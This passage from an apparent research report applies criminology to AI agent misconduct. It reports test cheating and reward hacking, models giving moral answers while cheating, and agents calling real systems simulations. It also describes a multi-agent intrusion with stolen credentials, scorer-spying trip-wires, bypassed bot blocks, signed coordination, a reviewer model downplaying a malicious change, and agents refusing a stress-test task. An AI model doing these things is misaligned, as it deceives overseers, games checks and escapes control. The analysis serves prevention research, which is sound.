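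Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested sanctions on AI agents in a simulated town where they could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. In one study, sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within about one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. A rule that blocked harmful actions before they took effect kept crime at zero and stopped 341 attempts over 18 runs.

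Such a rule guarantees zero crime, so the more informative result is that sanctions didn't change the main offender's behaviour. But that agent's prompt had set it up to offend, all the agents used Grok models, and the researchers had designed the system that performed well. They also found some support for deterrence among the other agents. There were fewer crimes in four of five paired comparisons when victims could prove a crime from a shared record.

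Carlsmith would avoid making any threats against AI systems. He thinks they may have interests that matter morally, and that a habit of threats between powerful agents could end very badly for everyone, including humans. He prefers to reward cooperation, for instance by giving a system limited control over a secure group of computers. The system has to want the reward, believe the offer and receive it only for cooperation that someone can verify. This should work best with weaker systems that couldn't just take more. But control over computers is one of the resources that the script in this report is meant to keep an agent from acquiring, so the limits on its use matter a great deal.

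Legal proposals tend to focus on the people behind the system. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, accepts that punishing AI could have some deterrent effect but concludes that the drawbacks and the legal upheaval make it unjustified. It prefers modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps wider civil liability. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building a compliance mechanism into agents in advance, and considers punishment only for humans who fail to do so or who delegate carelessly. Humans and companies have money and freedom to lose, so penalizing the developer is a more conventional use of deterrence than penalizing the model.

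### An auditor's notice and a clear rule

Ozer and Nti, in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether pressure, a warning or a rule changes how often agents cheat. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. For example, one task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, not to change the test file, and that a solution would be accepted only if it passed every test.

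Five models attempted each task once in each of six conditions, for a total of 600 episodes. Each condition had one of three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure or a threat of shutdown), with or without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote a solution that satisfied the faulty test. Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They later added two more models, marked with an asterisk in the table.

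| Model | Cheated, of 120 episodes | Without the notice | With the notice | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Never cheated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Never cheated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash* | 120 (100%) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
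| Kimi K3* | 83 (69%) | 95% | 43% | 84% |

In the registered sample, pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76 percent and the notice lowered them by 40 percent. Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several hypotheses, which makes a chance result more likely, and both effects then had a p-value of 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This leaves the average effects uncertain, but it doesn't show that they are zero.

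The differences between models are more useful for prevention, although Ozer and Nti examined them only after seeing the results. The notice seems to have worked on GPT-5.6 and Kimi but to have had little or no effect on Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini. Among the three registered models that cheated, repeated failure raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent, while the rate under a threat of shutdown was 67 percent. If fear of shutdown strongly motivated these agents, the threat should have had more effect.

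The models' answers about how they would act were a misleading guide to what they did. In an earlier part of the study, Ozer and Nti gave all seven models work dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers, compared with 64 times in 700 when the researchers asked them to imagine human impulses. GPT-5.6 never chose it in 200 dilemmas and usually gave moral reasons for refusing, but it cheated in 86 percent of the later coding episodes. Qwen and DeepSeek more often said they refused because they might get caught or lose their standing, yet the auditor's notice made almost no difference to their behavior.

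Ozer and Nti then ran 280 more episodes with all seven models and a clearer instruction: "If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes priority." None of the models cheated, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88 percent of the matching earlier episodes. In 279 of the 280 new episodes, the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict.

The result is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. The new text also told agents to explain the conflict in their report and said this was an acceptable outcome. Either the rule or this honest way to finish might have been enough on its own. This hardly matters to someone writing instructions, because both can go in the same prompt.

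These tasks differ greatly from power-seeking. The agents worked in containers with no network access, and cheating gained them no money, credentials or computing power. They mostly cheated by writing a bad solution in a file they were allowed to edit, which is reward hacking. The 27 episodes in which Qwen or DeepSeek edited the forbidden test file come closest to unsanctioned action. The conflict was also easy to describe in advance, but an operator who sends an agent to work for two days can't list every conflict it may meet.

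### Whether an agent knows it is breaking a rule

Burglars usually know they are breaking a rule, and many AI agents show a similar awareness when they cheat. Ozer and Nti had two language models read the reasoning from all 467 cheating episodes. In 97 percent, both models found that the agent had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. In 34 percent, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35 percent it considered whether someone would notice.

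Anthropic's incidents are harder to interpret, since some of its agents described real systems as a simulation. If an agent really believes this, much of the usual reasoning about offenders fails. The agent would believe that there is no victim to feel inhibited about and no real punishment to fear, so a warning about punishment would not deter it. The remedy would be to give it accurate information about its environment.

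But a stated belief can also be an excuse. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit it might be doing harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that the model's claims about a simulation were not simply honest mistakes, though it doesn't settle what the model believed.

In 1957, Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that offenders mostly accept society's rules and use justifications, such as "nobody got hurt", to suspend them. It has been hard to test whether the justification comes first and makes the offence possible, because researchers usually hear it afterwards. An AI agent may write down its reasoning before it acts, so Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest using these records to test the theory. The written reasoning may not cause the action, but researchers can still check whether certain justifications predict it.

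In one of the coding episodes, Qwen had been warned that an auditor would review its changes, but it edited the forbidden test file anyway, reasoning that a human auditor should understand why the fix was necessary. The warning gave the agent someone to justify the edit to, rather than removing an excuse. A notice that says who may approve an exception would leave less room for this than one that says only that someone is watching.

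### Changing the actor instead of the setting

Situational prevention became attractive partly because governments are bad at changing people's characters. But a developer can retrain a model and apply the change to every instance it runs afterwards. If this worked reliably, it could take less work than guarding every package registry and payment service that an agent might reach.

Some evidence suggests that training can make a large difference. Given the same contradictory tasks as the other models, the two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes, although nobody told them which instruction took priority. Ozer and Nti conclude that the gap between what a model says and does depends on the model and its training. That is plausible, but they compared finished products from different companies, so they can't tell which part of the training made the difference. The improvement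 in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 is closer to a test of retraining, although the company changed more than one thing between models.

Retraining can also go wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention that a weighting error trained an early version of an Anthropic model on misbehaviour, and the team restarted the training. Checking whether retraining has worked may be even harder. GPT-5.6 would have given acceptable answers if interviewed about shortcuts. Okamoto and colleagues found that average compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across their 12 models, and that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance.

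Some apparent dispositions may be too unstable for simple retraining. Ozer and Nti measured models' impatience with a questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Telling a model it was under pressure raised its measured impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when the model had already answered once. The models probably treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. A developer who trained away impatience in one kind of conversation couldn't assume it was gone from the other.

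The case for situational measures therefore has to change when the actor is an AI system. A developer may find it quite easy to alter the system's dispositions but has trouble confirming what they are. An engineer can confirm that a revoked key no longer works by trying it. Situational measures also protect organisations that have no influence over training, such as package registries, and they are available to an operator who faces an intrusion and can't wait for the next version of the model.

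Carlsmith expects this advantage to shrink as AI systems improve. He thinks restricting their options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, because a much more capable system could use strategies that humans would not anticipate or recognise in progress. Humans would then probably need other highly capable AI systems to help build the barriers and watch for attempts to cross them, and would have to know that they could trust those systems.

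## Where assumptions about identity, numbers and learning fail

A typical crime script follows one person, who can be in only one place at a time, and it stops when the police arrest that person. With an AI, it is less clear what counts as the actor. It could be one running instance, a group of instances, the model they all run, or a developer's successive models. Engineers can stop any of these, but what remains depends on which one they stop.

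### What counts as the actor

The choice also affects the number of events counted. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a rule by one agent or a coordinated set of agents. By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face is one incident, and so is a case in which one model made up nine earnings figures. The attack can also be counted by who was involved, as about 700 agents, two models or one developer.

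| If the actor is | The script follows | Stopping it means | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | One run, from its task to its last action | Ending the run | Its notes, any keys it found, and all the other instances |
| A group of instances | Roles, shared files and whichever agent gets furthest | Ending all the runs and closing the channels between them | The model's readiness to form another group |
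| A model | What its instances tend to do across many tasks | Withdrawing it from use | Other models, including any that learned from its output |
| A line of models | How habits change from one version to the next | Changing the training | Files and access that earlier versions left behind |

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, was already public and stayed available. Wijk and colleagues leave open whether the research model contributed indirectly to later products, for example by generating training data for them, because that question was outside their remit. If it did, withdrawing the model would have stopped its instances without removing everything it had passed on to those products.

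The boundaries of even a single instance are unclear. When an agent's container (its working environment) was reset, the agent's memory reverted to an earlier state, but the messages it had written stayed on the board. Some agents apparently began saving notes there for this reason. An agent reading its own notes after a reset was in much the same position as PHASEONE, which took over the notes of a different agent with the same task.

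The best choice of actor depends on the control. An engineer deciding whether to revoke a key can treat each instance as a separate actor. For something like the July intrusion, a collective track makes more sense. Its cast is a set of roles, and a scene is complete once any agent has completed it. In one episode, the agent responsible for keeping a modified test program in a cache stopped responding, and the program disappeared. A teammate with its own copy announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when no one objected. The first agent later came back and thanked the teammate. A script that followed only the first agent would show the work ending when that agent stopped responding, while a collective track would show a short gap. For a group like this, an engineer who stops a coordinator also needs to know how quickly another agent would take over.

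### Effort that only one agent has to make

Measures that increase effort work partly because a human offender can do only so much work in the time available. In one hour, 1,200 agents can do as much work as one agent working continuously for 50 days. Suppose one agent would need an average of 600 hours to find a working credential. If 600 agents search independently, with the same chance of success in every hour, one of them will find a credential in about an hour on average. Once that agent shares it, the others can stop searching.

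A secret that gives everyone the same access is therefore weak protection against a group, however hard it is to find. A credential that opens only one task's files and expires when the task ends gives an agent much less to share. Limits also have to apply to the group's combined actions. If each agent is allowed five failed logins, 1,200 agents get 6,000 attempts. A limit of five on the account they are attacking allows only five in total, though it also lets them lock out the account's owner.

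More work did not always produce more progress. PHASEONE noticed that many agents were duplicating one another's efforts, and other agents confidently but wrongly predicted when containers would reset. But a project could continue after the agents working on it had stopped. Agents stopped running soon after they submitted an answer, so none could watch the scorer at work. One proposed leaving a "trip-wire", a small script that would message the board when the scorer opened the file containing the flag. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on July 9, and a few got a signal back. The agent that had proposed the idea decided that its own trip-wire was too risky and deleted it minutes before submitting.

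Interest then faded until PHASEONE assigned other agents to the problem. Early on July 11, after many failures the day before, an agent's trip-wire sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The proposer had given up, as a cautious human might, but its idea was still in use two days later. An analyst therefore needs to count attempts across all runs, because measuring how long each agent persists would miss an idea that stays in use after its proposer gives up. One simple control against trip-wires is to stop an agent's background programs and close its connections before scoring begins.

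### Accomplices who need no introduction

A burglar who wants a partner has to find someone willing without approaching anyone who will tell the police. Criminologists call the places where potential co-offenders meet, such as a particular bar, convergence settings. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to the package repository, a shared notebook and public file hosts, where otherwise isolated agents came into contact.

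The agents formed a group quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. They often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents with identical tasks formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". Wijk and colleagues noticed hardly any bargaining and no agents that tried to free-ride.

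Similar dispositions did not solve every problem of trust, however. The board could not check identities, so any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action on a machine. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, which others could use to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI trains models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make such cooperation harder, although agents that are good at verifying messages could then cooperate more safely.

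Copies can also serve as guardians, as they did when Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as something harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol instance reviewing the case did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing instance suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because the agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no outright lie in either review, but they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes misled them.

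Campedelli raises the possibility of AI agents that police other agents. A human detective may sympathise with a suspect, but a policing agent could be a copy of the agent it investigates. The reviews are a reason to use a different model for the policing agent. That model might still share some of the same biases, so a person or a simple program should check its most important findings.

### Learning from one another or reacting alike

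Social learning theory holds that people learn crime much as they learn anything else, by imitating others and being rewarded for what they do. The theory seems to fit agents that share working exploits. But instances of the same model may also respond to a problem in the same way without any contact, and an observer who sees only the result could easily mistake this for imitation.

In July, some agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently, while another copied one. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder as its mailbox and announced it to the others, but no one ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea and thought of it as a new convention, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Some hours after that, a third agent made an inbox, and within about seven minutes a fourth had inspected it and copied the design. The investigators could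 distinguish invention from copying only because they had the agents' written reasoning.

The agents themselves could get this wrong. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a different board about five hours earlier. When agents began replying to its messages, it concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, although its own message had prompted many of them.

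If agents learn a method from one another, deleting the file or closing the channel should slow its spread. If they just react alike, isolated instances will keep reinventing it, and the developer has to change the task or the training. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that telling these explanations apart would require logs showing what each agent saw before it acted, and runs with no shared channel. For example, if 30 of 100 agents used a trick after seeing a note about it, and 10 of 100 used it without a note, contact would account for about 20 of the 30 cases. The researchers would need to choose at random which agents see the note, because in July the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

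Agents may spread restraint in the same way. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents were supposed to invent new kinds of misaligned behaviour for a stress test. One agent recorded its discomfort in a notebook and declined. Later agents that shared the notebook declined too, and the staff did not notice for three days because the usual measurements looked normal. The later agents may have followed the first one's example, or they may have independently reacted to the task in the same way. Closing the notebook might have stopped the refusals from spreading, but the staff would also have lost the record that explained them.

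An agent can pass instructions to its own later self. During long tasks, some agents write summaries that replace the earlier part of their working memory. One OpenAI model put instructions into 27 of these summaries, including a persona "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that this has no human counterpart. Deleting shared files would not remove such instructions, so someone has to inspect the summaries as well. Training may also pass on habits. Transluce considers its records consistent with learning across training runs, but not proof of it. A collective track should therefore record whether a method is passed on through a file, a summary or the model's weights, since each requires a different intervention.

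### Harm that no single agent causes

Campedelli argues for a criminology of machines, starting from the observation that AI agents increasingly deal with one another without a human in between. He draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats both people and objects as participants if they change what others do. In his account, agency does not require consciousness. It has a computational side (the agent can plan, decide and learn), a social side (it can alter the relationships around it) and a legal side (rights and duties), though AI systems do not currently have legal personhood.

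He distinguishes two ways groups of agents might break rules. People may build the agents for crime, in which case responsibility is fairly easy to trace. Or misconduct may emerge from interactions among agents that are individually aligned with human values. His hypothetical example is a network of legitimate investment assistants that gradually discover how to exploit loopholes or deceive clients. He also cites pricing programs that have learned to keep prices high without being told to collude.

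A script for one agent can miss harm that arises from how several agents interact. For example, two shops' pricing agents might each learn that any price cut brings an immediate cut from the other shop, so both keep their prices high. Each agent's log contains only ordinary steps, such as checking a competitor's price and setting its own, and no scene looks like an offence. The collective track for this case would have to record how many sellers use similar agents and how quickly each agent sees the others' prices. Engineers would also have to test the agents together, because testing either one alone would find nothing wrong.

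The July intrusion only partly supports Campedelli's warning, because many of the agents had been trying to cheat before they met. It is better evidence that interaction can amplify misconduct than that it can make well-behaved agents misbehave. The pricing studies come closer to showing the latter.

Like Campedelli, Tacconelli proposes a new field in *The Rise of Machine Criminology*. He wants researchers to investigate why intelligent systems engage in criminal conduct, which he thinks the long debate about legal liability has neglected. Jakubski instead describes AI agents as highly advanced, adaptive tools that change the relationship between a perpetrator and the criminal act, not as a new kind of perpetrator. That description fits a fraudster's chatbot well but the July attack poorly, because no human directed the attack, although OpenAI had built the environment and set the tasks.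 A script can accommodate both views by listing the agents as actors and the people responsible for them as handlers.

### When there is no place to meet

Yar (2005) questioned whether routine activity theory, in which a crime requires an offender and a target to meet, could work online. Physical places are a fixed distance apart and people use them at fairly regular times, so criminologists can study who is likely to meet whom. Online environments lack this stability in distance and timing. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts could largely be transferred or adapted, but that the remaining differences made it a mistake to apply the whole theory unchanged.

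Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested the theory's concepts by examining what was associated with becoming a victim of six cybercrimes in a sample of 9,161. Visibility clearly mattered. Accessibility and personal guardianship, meaning what people do to protect themselves, had mixed results across the crimes. A target's value and its technical guardianship made almost no difference. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes*, note that other studies have also disagreed about how well the theory applies online.

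Lemieux and Abouzeid regard the 2016 study as partly vindicating the use of the theory online. This support is limited, because the study tested which features of a target predict victimisation, not whether offenders and targets have to converge. The study also gives no reason to drop technical controls on AI agents. A weak association between technical protection and victimisation in a human sample is little evidence about whether a closed network boundary would contain an agent.

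Place still mattered in July, in the sense that an agent's position on a network affected what it could reach, though physical distance did not. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and agents then sent requests through a hijacked sandbox at another company. Time mattered less, because a message could wait on the board until another agent arrived. After July 13, a later set of agents found the board and began using the earlier agents' signing scheme.

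For AI agents, the "setting" column of a script should therefore describe what the agent can connect to, from which network address and with what permissions. It should also state how long stored messages and open logins last, since two agents can cooperate without running at the same time.

### How quickly a script goes out of date

A script for stealing cars can remain useful for years if manufacturers keep using the same locks. Scripts for AI agents may become outdated much faster. In the copying experiment by Air and colleagues, the step that stopped most Claude models changed within nine months. The July agents changed their methods within a week. They first put messages in folder names, then worked out how to split files across thousands of entries, and then added mailboxes and signatures.

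The agents' needs changed much less. They still had to identify one another and pass on results. A script should therefore name each scene by its function, such as "give another agent a working credential", and keep a dated list of the methods seen so far. Engineers need the list because they can only block specific methods. Cornish preferred detailed scripts for a similar reason.

Each new model is a reason to repeat some tests. A script that treats copying weights as difficult may understate the risk from the next model, while one based on Mythos 5 may overstate the risk from its successors, which behaved better. Warnings and rules, such as the auditor's notice in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, need retesting because they depend on how the model responds. Sandboxes also need retesting because a more capable model may find a flaw that earlier ones missed. A new model will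 not make a revoked key work again, so checks of that kind can be less frequent.

Campedelli gives another reason to expect scripts based on human offenders to become less reliable. Developers are running short of high-quality human writing and increasingly train models on text from other models. He argues that, without enough human data, this will gradually make models behave less like people. He illustrates the argument formally but has not measured such a drift in agents' misconduct, and developers can influence it through their choice of training data. The possibility is still a reason to check a script against recent logs before assuming that an agent will act as a burglar or fraudster would.

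The limited displacement that criminologists find among human offenders may also be a poor guide to AI agents. The July agents were already pursuing alternatives before anyone blocked anything. Within the same few days, different groups tried to replace the program they were attacking, alter their transcripts and interfere with the scoring process. Closing one of these routes would have left agents already working on the others.

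Agents do not always find another way. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, one agent thought the resulting error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that its credential had stopped working and that this line of work could not continue. On the same day, though, other agents went back to attacking OpenAI's package repository. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend checking for displacement after every countermeasure. For AI agents, this means following every track until all the runs have ended, because someone checking only Hugging Face's servers would have seen only that the attack there had stopped.
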